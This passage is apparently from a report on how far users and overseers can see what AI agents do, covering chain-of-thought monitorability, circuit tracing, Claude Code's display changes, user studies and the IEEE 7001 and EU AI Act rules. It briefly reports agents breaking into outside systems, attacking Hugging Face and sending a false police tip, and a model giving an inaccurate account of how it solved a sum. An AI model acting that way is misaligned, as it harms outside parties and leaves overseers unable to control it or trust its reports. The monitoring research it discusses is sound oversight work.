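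Some of the alarm subsided after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, had called the report "very bad if true" but then welcomed the news that the increase in depth seemed minor. Another researcher quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* compared a few loops to a few extra layers, and said that around a hundred passes before each token would be worrying. That comparison seems fair on the published evidence, though outsiders cannot count the loops themselves.

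### Putting a network's activity into words

If a model's reasoning stays in its internal numbers, someone who wants to read it has to find patterns in those numbers and describe them. This is the aim of interpretability research. One of the best-documented methods is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025 and applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works roughly as follows:

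1. Researchers train a second network to imitate the model's layers using "features", patterns of activity of which only a few are active at a time. For Haiku they used 30 million.
2. They look at the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer. They draw the result as a graph and remove the weaker connections.
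4. They change some of the features inside the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The fourth step is the main check on whether the description is faithful. Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin", and the graph shows an intermediate "Texas" feature. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a plausible label because it shows that the feature had the effect indicated in the graph.

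The effort can be worthwhile because a model may give users a clear account of a method it did not use. When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku worked along two paths at once, one to estimate the sum and the other to find its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The method takes a lot of work and often fails. Anthropic said that even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours to understand, and that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. In a smaller research model, the imitation chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers add corrections, which nobody can read, for whatever the features miss. A looped model would probably add to the work, because a layer receives different numbers on each pass and may do something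 different with them.

Labels can also mislead. R5's display showed "Detect Human" when its sensor detected only heat, and a feature labelled "dose already taken" might respond to any mention of tablets. Researchers can test a label by using it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, but someone has to do this for every label that a user might rely on.

No widely used agent appears to offer its users anything like this. Researchers can explore such graphs for some open-weight models on the website Neuronpedia, but reading them takes training. OpenAI is working on monitors with direct access to a network's activity, which Pachocki hopes to combine with monitoring of the text. Such a monitor could alert the company to a problem, but the woman in the flat might still not learn why her robot had stayed on its dock.

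### Should developers give up designs that nobody can read?

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, when agents from several companies broke into outside systems and one company's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. To assign blame for such an act, an investigator needs to know whether the agent misread, followed or ignored its instructions, and the action alone may not show which.

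The best evidence for the argument comes from one of those incidents, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt, who helped investigate, says the investigators relied heavily on the agents' reasoning text. Circuit tracing could hardly have replaced that text, because it takes hours of work for a few dozen words.

There is also a case for acting early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described readable reasoning as a new and "fragile" opportunity for safety. Its authors included Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If one company alone gives up readable reasoning, it gains an advantage and puts pressure on the others to follow. Safety researcher Alex Mallen expects that returning to readable models would then be very hard.

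A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan or a misreading, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, even though models often leave out hints that influenced them. Some work needs no explanation, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can check without knowing how the model found it. But the woman with the medicine robot needs one, because she can't tell whether the robot was right to stay still just by seeing it do so.

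Defining the forbidden designs is harder. A rule against loops would still allow a network with twice as many ordinary layers, which could do as much unwritten reasoning. It also wouldn't address the causes Pachocki lists, none of which requires a loop. D'Oro and colleagues warn that a better-performing agent may be more of a black box, so developers barred from using one technique could switch to another with the same problem.

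Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI who is quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives the best reply to the case for a ban. He wants a law that makes it routine for independent experts to examine companies' designs and report candidly to the government and the public. Without such assessments, he says, people argue over technical claims on social media with almost no facts, as if they had to judge a listed company's finances without audited accounts. Whatever the architecture, an auditor could measure how much reasoning a model does without writing it down and how well its text predicts its behaviour.

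Ball is right about what to measure, but restraint is still needed. *Astra is hard to monitor* also favours such audits, but argues that until they exist, alarm at the apparent breach of a well-chosen taboo is the best that public debate can do. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well, but it has not said what the limit is. Auditors could establish how many loops a network has, but they would struggle to find out why it had done something if they could not read its reasoning.

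A sensible rule would therefore limit how much reasoning a model may do without writing it down, have outsiders check compliance, and relax the limit only when interpretability can provide the information that the written reasoning used to. This would protect users mainly by helping companies and investigators, and it would not oblige anyone to show the woman what they had read.

Even if the model stayed unreadable, her robot's makers could let it propose skipping a round and have an ordinary program allow the skip only for a listed reason, such as a recorded dose, a changed schedule or a cancelled prescription. The program could then accurately report to her that it let the robot stay on its dock because the camera recorded a dose at 1.31. She still wouldn't know why the model proposed skipping the round, but she would know which record to dispute.

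## What working agents show their users: Claude Code and two experiments

Programmers, like the woman in the flat, often need to know which records an agent relied on. For users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, those records are mostly files. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, stopped naming the files the agent had read and instead showed a line such as "Read 3 files".

The product's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) contained little warning of this. In the closest item for that day, Anthropic wrote that collapsed groups of reads and searches would appear in the present tense while the agent was working and in the past tense afterwards.

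### Why users wanted the file names

On 11 February the change came up on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team joined the thread as bcherny. Users told him what they had used the names for.

Many users wanted to be able to stop the agent early. One often interrupted it after seeing which files it was reading and gave it a little more context, which saved thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer explained that an agent can easily pick the wrong file in a large company's code, where files with "payment" in their names may belong to different parts of the business. This user watched the file names for the first few seconds and then moved on, often to another Claude session. Another user pressed Escape whenever the agent began searching a whole directory tree for a fact it had lost when the program condensed the conversation. The user could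 have supplied the fact immediately and wished the agent would ask for it.

A count of files doesn't help with any of this. One user asked what anyone was supposed to do with the number, and another thought a spinning symbol would be just as informative. If the medicine robot reported "Checked 2 records", the woman still couldn't tell whether one of them came from the camera.

The change was hardest on people who cannot see the screen. A screen reader speaks text aloud in order, so its user cannot glance at a line and skip it. One such user, the chief technology officer of an accessibility company, told Boris Cherny that the new display left a choice between no information and all of it. The file names had been a usable middle ground. "Read 3 files" conveyed nothing, and the fuller "verbose" display added long passages that a screen reader user had to listen to.

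Some people wanted to see less. One participant in the same thread asked for an option to hide all the code and show only summaries, plans, decisions and questions.

### The company's reply and what changed

Cherny replied that the agent now produced too much output for the display. When Claude Code was new, it could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days, and users complained that its output overwhelmed them. It also ran in a terminal, a plain text window with a single font size, which on some computers is slow to redraw. The team had tried the shorter display internally for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. When a user pressed him about hiding more, he wrote, "I don't think we're there yet," but he expected to show less as models improved.

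The overload is a weak argument against showing file names, even though it is real, because three names take up only a little more room than "Read 3 files". Several programmers also rejected the point about slow terminals, which have handled far more text for decades. Showing the names didn't require any new recording either, because the agent has to name a file to open it.

File names are also more reliable evidence than reasoning text, which can leave out what influenced the model. A displayed file name records something the program did. It doesn't show whether the file affected the result, but it can let a user see that the agent is looking in the wrong place. Anthropic's Cat Wu told Willison in an interview that she used to watch the early version in much the same way, reading every permission request carefully and repeatedly asking whether it had checked particular files.

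Cherny's team had by then changed verbose mode to show the file names and keep the model's reasoning behind a keyboard shortcut. Users who remembered the longer output did not expect this, and Cherny agreed that the team should probably have renamed the mode. On 17 February, according to Anthropic's changelog, the ordinary display began to show the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working. That helps someone who watches the first few seconds, but not someone who comes back later to find out what the agent read.

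Two later changes made settings more important. In the spring, Anthropic turned off summaries of the model's reasoning by default in interactive sessions, though users could restore them with a setting. This change may explain the complaints Bloomberg heard in London in May. In April, Anthropic also began saving a user's choice of verbose mode in the settings file. Users could therefore get much of the information back if they knew it was missing and which setting to change.

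### Approving a plan before the agent starts

A user who cannot watch every step can ask to see the steps in advance. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model drafts a list of steps before it changes anything. The user approves or rejects the plan, and the agent carries out the approved version. Since December 2025, users who reject a plan have been able to type what should change. Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju call this "plan-then-execute" in the title of a 2025 study of trust and team performance when people use such agents as daily assistants.

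Approving the plan before work begins helps because correcting a sentence is easier than undoing an afternoon's work. The plan is also in the user's language, because a language model can write one on request, whereas R5's designers had to draw a plan and label its parts.

But a written plan doesn't control the agent the way R5's reactive plan controls the robot. R5's planner can only start behaviours in its plan. A language model reads its plan as text, along with everything else in the conversation, and then produces the next action. It will often follow the plan, but it can do something else. One user in the Hacker News thread often saw Claude write that it needed to look at several things to understand a problem and then not look at them. That was reasoning text rather than an approved plan, but the model reads both the same way.

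The model that wrote the plan may not be the one that carries it out. In August 2025 Anthropic added a setting that uses one model, Opus, for planning and another, Sonnet, for everything else. The plan itself could also change after the user approved it. In cloud sessions of Cowork, the company's simpler companion product, a hook (a small program that runs automatically at set points) could replace the approved plan with a different one before the model read it. Anthropic removed that ability in November 2026.

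Some departures from a plan are sensible. The medicine robot's reactive plan has conditions that send it back to pick up a dropped tablet. A written plan is more often a single list of steps, so when a file is missing, the model has to improvise. An agent that stuck to the list would be easier to predict but would fail more often. As a reasonable compromise, the agent could stop and ask again whenever it is about to do something the plan does not cover. That would require a separate check on each action, since the model might not notice that it had departed from the plan.

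Users who need a guarantee can get one from a permission rule, which an ordinary program enforces. Since October 2026, for example, a Claude Code setting has blocked the file-editing tools from writing outside the chosen folders, regardless of the model's plan.

Approving a plan can also lead people to watch the agent less closely. In January 2026 Anthropic added a keyboard shortcut to plan mode that selects the option to accept all edits automatically. Someone who uses it may not look again until the work is done. If the display then shows only "Read 3 files", they will have difficulty comparing what the agent did with what they approved.

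### Pointing out choices while the agent works

Even a plan that the agent follows exactly leaves many details for the model to decide as it works. Sidecar, the assistant that Pu and colleagues built to read a running agent's reasoning and work, points out some of these details while the user waits.

The 12 daily users interviewed beforehand were engineers, designers and researchers at a large technology company. They couldn't tell how long a wait would last, and one said the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". While they waited, eleven turned to other work and seven to their phones or social media. One reported missing the end of a run "all the time", even while watching for it. They wanted something useful to do, but nothing that popped up and demanded attention.

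Pu and colleagues therefore made Sidecar a panel next to the agent in the same browser tab. It has a chat box for questions about the work in progress and two kinds of card. A decision card shows a choice the agent made that the prompt had left open. For example, if someone asks for a web tool to organise a shared meal, the agent has to decide how many dishes a given number of guests will need. A decision card can show that the agent picked a formula for this, along with the code. An exploration card suggests something the user may not have thought of, such as tracking allergies. Sidecar can't act on the agent's work, so people could try out half-formed ideas in the chat without triggering any changes.

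This took far more engineering than displaying a line with a file name. Sidecar has to detect when a wait begins and ends. It pieces together the agent's code from the incoming data, because the page does not show all of it. It also takes still frames from generated videos. A second language model turns this material into cards. Each agent website needed its own adapter. Pu and colleagues also tried to predict how long each wait would last, but the estimates were too inaccurate to use.

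Sixteen employees of a large technology company tested Sidecar. Each worked for about 15 minutes on a task with it and about 15 minutes on a similar task without it. Eight made short promotional videos, and the other eight built a browser game and a tool for organising a shared meal. The typical wait was a little over a minute in both cases. People spent 35% of their waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. Afterwards they rated both experiences from 1 to 7. The table gives the median ratings.

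| What people rated | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.018 |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.021 |
| I made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.004 |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.003 |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.268 |
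| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.242 |

The gains in understanding and in noticing unrequested choices could easily be due to chance. The other differences remained significant after correcting for the number of questions. So Sidecar kept people on the task and made them think of other options, but the ratings do not establish that it made the agent more transparent to them.

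The interviews afterwards were more favourable to Sidecar. Six participants said they noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised that something else might be better and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared. A study of 16 people can easily miss a modest improvement like this, so a larger one might confirm it.

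Mental demand doubled, and people welcomed the part that came from thinking harder about their own task. They were less happy with cards about something several steps ahead. One person said it felt like deciding "the smaller things at the same time as the big things". Some cards were also about the wrong subject. A designer who didn't write code got cards about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had found its spacing and font. People opened 45 of the 112 cards that Sidecar offered.

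Sidecar's ratings may be slightly inflated, because participants gave them at the end, knowing which version was new, and five mentioned its novelty. The researchers did not measure whether the finished videos and tools were better with Sidecar. Participants rated their own success about equally with and without it.

### Showing the answers the agent did not give

A decision card shows a user that the agent made a choice, but usually not how a different choice would have changed the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) argues that users often need to know this too, and uses an imaginary teacher as an example.

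The teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults, giving the ages because children's tickets are probably cheaper. The agent returns a price. The teacher reviews what the agent did, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On arrival, the teacher learns of an unexpected surcharge, because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

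The teacher was careful, and the record was accurate. The price was correct for the question as asked, but not for this class. The teacher needed to know that residence affected the price to catch the mistake, and a list of the agent's steps does not explain that. Approving a plan would not have helped either if the plan only said to look up the price of each kind of ticket.

The agent could have asked where the children lived. But a complex task may involve dozens of such assumptions, and few people want to answer a question about each one. The agent could also have guessed from a profile of the teacher, but this raises privacy concerns and fails when circumstances change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose letting the agent finish and then showing the user other reasonable choices it could have made and the result of each. For the teacher, the agent could simply show one price for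 residents and another for visitors.

They tested the idea on data analysis, where different choices produce numbers that are easy to compare. The 48 participants knew some statistics but were not experts. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and the other was how size affects the chances of winning fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers used nine analyses that experts considered defensible. The results ranged from negative to positive, so an agent could reach opposite conclusions without making a mistake.

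Every participant saw a single analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the highest or lowest result. Half of the participants saw three analyses for their other question, and half saw all nine. They marked what they believed on a scale before and after. The researchers then calculated how far each person had moved towards an extreme result:

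weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given the result a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. When a person saw several results, the researchers calculated the weight from the one that person had moved towards.

| Measure | Effect of seeing several analyses | Plausible range |
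|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
| Distance from the middle result, in standard deviations | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | +103 to +173 |
| Mental load from the difficulty of the task, 1 to 9 | +0.67 | +0.24 to +1.09 |
| Mental load from the way it was presented, 1 to 9 | +0.41 | +0.01 to +0.80 |
| Useful mental effort, 1 to 9 | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

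The weight of advice fell by a large amount. In the example above, the person would end up at about 3 instead of 6. The drawbacks were more than two extra minutes of reading and a somewhat heavier mental load. The increase in useful effort, the kind that goes into learning, is too small and uncertain to matter much.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues interpret the fall as a reduction in overreliance. That is fair, but the design may overstate how bad the problem usually is. People who saw a single analysis always saw an extreme one, and a middling analysis from an agent would have misled them less. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people hold on to an unrepresentative answer, but not how often agents give one. The researchers also discarded some outlying weight-of-advice values, which they had not planned to do.

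After seeing several conflicting results, participants moved their best guess towards the middle but became hardly any less certain. The range of answers they marked as plausible was barely wider than after one result.

Showing people nine analyses instead of three made little difference. Those who saw nine gave the extreme result 0.08 less weight and took about 26 seconds longer, and either difference could be due to chance. With only 24 people in each group, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from the longer display. The three analyses were also well chosen, since they gave the lowest, middle and highest results. An agent would have to run all nine to find them, so the shorter display would save the user time without reducing the computing needed.

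Few people would have looked for the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked the 48 participants what they would try next, only six named a specific change to the analysis, such as a different statistical model. This is the study's best evidence against relying on an ordinary trace, which leaves users to work out what else the agent might have done.

About two-thirds of participants preferred seeing several analyses, and some felt it gave them more control. But one person picked the analysis that best matched what they already believed, and two worried that researchers could pick whichever result suited them. Another participant wanted the agent to recommend one analysis but still show the rest, which seems a sensible default.

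Experts had specified these analyses, so the experiment does not show whether an agent could produce a good set of alternatives by itself. The participants came mostly from one university, and some found the task confusing. Nobody has yet tested such a display on purchases like the teacher's, where an agent can look up two ticket prices but can't buy both sets of tickets to see which one causes trouble at the door.

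The medicine robot's whole display could fit on two lines. If the camera's entry is right, the woman has had her tablet and the robot stays on its dock. If the entry is wrong, the dose is still due and the robot should bring it. She would see that the robot's decision depended on the camera's entry, and she would probably remember the peppermint.

### What the builders of multi-agent systems want to see

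Splitting a job among several agents creates more choices to show users and makes those choices easier to hide. Claude Code can hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and report back. In auto mode, an automatic check decides whether an agent's action may go ahead. Until November 2026, if this check returned no answer about a subagent's action, the main view didn't show that. Anthropic then added a notice and, a few days later, a list from which users can reopen finished subagents.

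Naik and colleagues interviewed 13 builders. Eight had technical jobs, and the other five included product managers and designers. As developers, they wanted a lot of detail. One wanted to know what information each agent had at every decision, because errors could enter there. Another wanted to know what information the agent fetched and why, how it chose a tool, and the order in which the agents exchanged messages.

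A complete record is hard to use, though. One developer complained that the agents "talk a lot" and wanted to jump to the relevant part of their conversation. The developers also disagreed about how to display the messages. One suggested a group chat if that is how the agents work, and a flow diagram if they follow a fixed process. Another objected that conversations between agents are no reason to give people a chat window, and suggested speech instead.

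The builders mostly proposed giving end users less information, such as a summary of the system's purpose, strengths and weaknesses. One expected customers to ask first for proof that the system worked. Another had tried showing users the model's stated confidence in each reply, and had considered letting them hide replies below a chosen confidence level. That would be useful only if the stated confidence matched how often the model was right, which someone would have to check.

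The other evidence supports the builders' opinions only in part. Claude Code's users were technical people, but they wanted only the file names. The designer who tried Sidecar had no use for the algorithm but wanted to know about the font. The teacher needed to know about a single assumption. In each case, the useful information was what the person could act on, and job titles were a poor guide to it. Naik and colleagues similarly advise designers to ask which information a particular audience can use. They add that summaries written for users may leave out what an auditor needs, so a company may have to keep the full record even if few users open it.

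One of the builders described what the paper's title calls a "catch-22". Businesses need transparency to trust such a system in the long run, but at first they only want to know whether the system works, so builders have little reason to make it transparent early. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. A log started only then won't cover the run that failed.

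## What standards and law require: IEEE 7001 and the EU AI Act

A standard or a law can make developers plan for transparency before anything goes wrong. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, spells out what users should be able to learn from an agent. The European Union's AI Act is binding but gives users much less information.

### A scale for each group

IEEE published its standard in March 2022. According to the AI Standards Hub's entry for *IEEE 7001-2021* (2022), the standard is free to read and covers software such as medical diagnosis systems as well as care robots. Winfield and colleagues describe the draft and say its working group wanted levels of transparency that an assessor could test.

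IEEE 7001 has separate transparency scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level from 1 up describes a property, and the assessor has to determine whether the system demonstrably has it.

A robot can score well for investigators and still score 0 for users. It complies with IEEE 7001 once it reaches level 1 for a single group, so Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to report the individual scores. The standard doesn't set a target score. Makers are supposed to choose one by assessing the ethical harm the product could do if it failed.

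The working group also had to decide whether to describe what well-designed products already did or ask for more. It set level 1 at existing good practice and made each higher level harder to meet, although some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research.

### What each user level demands

Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) list the user levels in *Mind The Gap*. They take them from the August 2021 draft, which they say did not differ significantly from the published standard for their purposes. Winfield and colleagues give a shorter version for robots that leaves level 5 undefined. The table combines the two lists and adds what each level would require of an agent's design.

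| Level | What the user gets | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual or similar information on how the agent behaves in different circumstances | No change to the agent, but makers who can predict its behaviour |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | A simulation that matches the real software, including after updates |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A record of the latest decision and what led to it |
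| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if …?" | A way to try out decisions on an imagined situation without acting |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A live feed of decisions, and some knowledge of the user |

The user levels are not cumulative, so a maker can provide the "why" function without the simulation.

For level 3, Winfield and colleagues cite the "why did you do that?" button that Koeman and colleagues designed for belief-desire-intention agents. R5 could have a similar button if somebody wrote a program to turn its trace into sentences. A language model could generate an answer without any log, but the answer might not be faithful.

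The standard's definition of transparency rules out false or deceptive information, so an invented reason should not count as transparent. But an assessor could detect an invented reason only by comparing the answer with a record, and the user scale does not require one. The investigators' scale requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements at level 2, adds the robot's main decisions at level 3, and adds the reasons for those decisions at level 4. In practice, a maker who wants to give users a trustworthy "why" button needs roughly the record that level 4 requires for investigators.

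Level 4 for users is harder to provide. With a reactive plan like R5's, a program could feed in imagined sensor readings and report which drive would take control. With a language model, the developer could run the agent repeatedly in a simulated version of the situation. Asking the model what it would do would take less computation, but its answer might not match what it then does.

R5's display came close to level 5 because it showed decisions continuously. But users had to adjust the display themselves, and level 5 requires the explanation to adapt to them.

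IEEE 7001 sets levels of transparency but does not specify how to achieve them. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* used the standard to design a more transparent service robot. The changes were more and better information from the robot, gestures to accompany its speech, and signs in the room. Another team working from the same levels could have built a log with a button instead.

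### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the scales on two fictional products. One of them, RoboTED, is a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs over the internet, and motorised limbs for shuffling and crawling. An earlier risk assessment listed several dangers: a child might come to believe the bear cared for them, parents might trust it too much, and hackers might get in. It also listed the bear's lack of an event data recorder, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate. For the transparency assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the makers have since added one.

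The other product is a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes. Its maker, nextVac, uses the scales before designing it, to specify what it should achieve.

| Group | RoboTED's assessed levels | Levels nextVac specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

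The bear meets its transparency levels for users through a manual that explains the risks to parents and an online visual guide for parents and children. It reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it starts up or wakes. It reaches level 2 for lawyers because its makers can provide the ethical risk assessment.

The bear can earn these scores without giving a child any way to find out why it has just crawled away. An investigator couldn't learn the reason from its log either, because level 2 covers sensor readings and movements but not decisions. That seems too little transparency for a talking toy that may deceive the child who owns it.

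The vacuum cleaner's maker has a better case for stopping at level 2 for users, because the robot has only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds indicate which one it is carrying out. Winfield and colleagues see value in making a company justify the levels it leaves out, which would have been harder for RoboTED's makers.

### Three articles of the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider is roughly the developer, the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organization that uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. The woman's care company is therefore a deployer, but her daughter would not be one if she had bought the robot for her mother privately.

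Many of the Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. They must describe features that help explain the system's output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system may have none.

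Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The article also covers deepfakes, other generated content and systems that recognise emotions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a right to know about a particular decision. A person can demand an explanation if a deployer used the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them that had legal or similarly serious effects, and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems, and it applies only where other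 EU law does not already provide it.

| Article | Who owes it | Who receives it | What they receive | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions and an interpretable system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 50 | Provider | Anyone dealing directly with the AI | Notice that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | The AI's role and the decision's main elements | Formally 2 August 2026, but see below |

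None of these articles clearly requires a live view of an agent's goals, readings or current step. A provider could satisfy Article 13 with such a display, but instructions and a readable output might be enough, and the deployer doesn't have to pass either on to the person living with the robot. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation after the decision, which the deployer can provide without looking inside the software.

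BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an AlgoSoc article, the right is likely to have limited effect because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

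### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026 for most systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not affect the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

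The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk, on which it depends, will not apply until December 2027. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones most of the chapter on high-risk systems, including those rules, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A company could well argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk systems to explain.

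If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start, they will generally apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A care robot bought privately in 2027 might therefore never come under the high-risk rules, even if a new model with the same abilities would.

### Official guidance on agents

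The AI Act has no separate rules for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents "preliminary". According to a commentary from Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding rules for agents through the Omnibus but decided against it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) cover AI agents. An agent must tell the people it deals with that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, for instance when it makes a booking or negotiates a contract. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself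 to the person instructing it at every new interaction and at "key steps", such as when it asks for authorisation, reports back or relies on another AI system's output.

Under the guidelines, providers also cannot rely on terms and conditions alone, or on vague words such as "assistant", to notify people. One prominent notice is usually enough, since people learn to ignore a banner they see constantly. But the Commission expects reminders when an AI system deals with elderly people, gives health advice or might attract someone's affection, and when people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing.

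The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. In its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (20 July 2026), the Commission planned to adopt them formally once the translations were ready. Its web page for the guidelines describes them as adopted.

The Commission hopes that telling people they are dealing with AI will help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, which is a lot to expect from a notice.

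### The medicine robot and the ticket buyer

At level 1 of IEEE 7001's user scale, the woman would get a manual that might warn her about the camera. At level 2, she could practise with a simulated robot and perhaps see it make such a mistake. At level 4, she could ask what the robot would do if she ate a sweet shortly before a dose was due, but she would have to think of the question. At level 5, a well-designed robot could tell her at 1.31 that it had just counted her tablet as taken, and she could correct it before it skipped the round.

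Level 3 seems to suit the two o'clock case except in its wording. In the robot version, the function explains the robot's "previous action", but at two o'clock the robot stayed on the dock and took no action. A robot built to follow this wording literally might explain why it had brought the morning tablet. Its designers would have to treat a decision not to act as an event, record it and let her ask about it. The general wording, which refers to the system's most recent activity, has the same problem.

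The AI Act would help her less. If the robot were legally a medical device, it might count as high-risk, and the care company would then be entitled to information about the camera's accuracy from August 2028. If her daughter had bought the robot privately, there would be no deployer to receive that information. Article 86 would not apply, because AI in a medical device is not an Annex III use and because no deployer made the decision at two o'clock to leave her without her tablet. If a public authority had used an Annex III system to decide whether she qualified for home care, she could ask the authority to explain that decision.

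Article 50 probably entitles her to a notice that she is dealing with AI. The European Commission treats AI in a household appliance as obvious if it only helps run the appliance, but not AI in a realistic robot pet. The medicine robot is somewhere in between. Its visible machinery makes it more obvious that it is a machine, but the Commission wants providers to assume less about what is obvious to elderly users. A cautious manufacturer would have the robot introduce itself as AI and remind her from time to time, though it might still not mention the camera.

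Suppose the purchasing agent is buying aquarium tickets for a teacher's class in an EU country, and the aquarium charges extra for children from outside the city. If the agent emails the aquarium, it has to disclose that it is an AI acting for the teacher. It also has to identify itself to the teacher when it asks for permission to buy. But it does not have to mention that it has assumed all the children live in the city, which is what the teacher needs to know before approving the purchase.

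The school would be the deployer, since the teacher is using the agent for work, but neither Article 13 nor Article 86 would apply because buying tickets is very unlikely to be a high-risk use. IEEE 7001 covers software agents too, and its level 3 would let the teacher ask why the agent had arrived at that price. The agent could truthfully reply that it had looked up the price on the aquarium's website, without mentioning its assumption. Level 4 would let the teacher ask about children from elsewhere, but a teacher who thought to ask that would hardly need the answer.

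The AI Act does not give either user a right to see what a particular decision depended on while they can still do something about it. IEEE 7001 provides for this only if the maker chooses to meet its higher levels and interprets them generously.

### Does this produce understanding or paperwork?

Critics of fixed requirements argue that companies will produce whatever satisfies an assessor's checklist. RoboTED is some evidence for this, since it met its user levels with a manual and a visual guide, and nobody checked whether parents or children had understood them. Article 13 requires instructions to be both concise and complete, and a company worried about liability will probably favour completeness.

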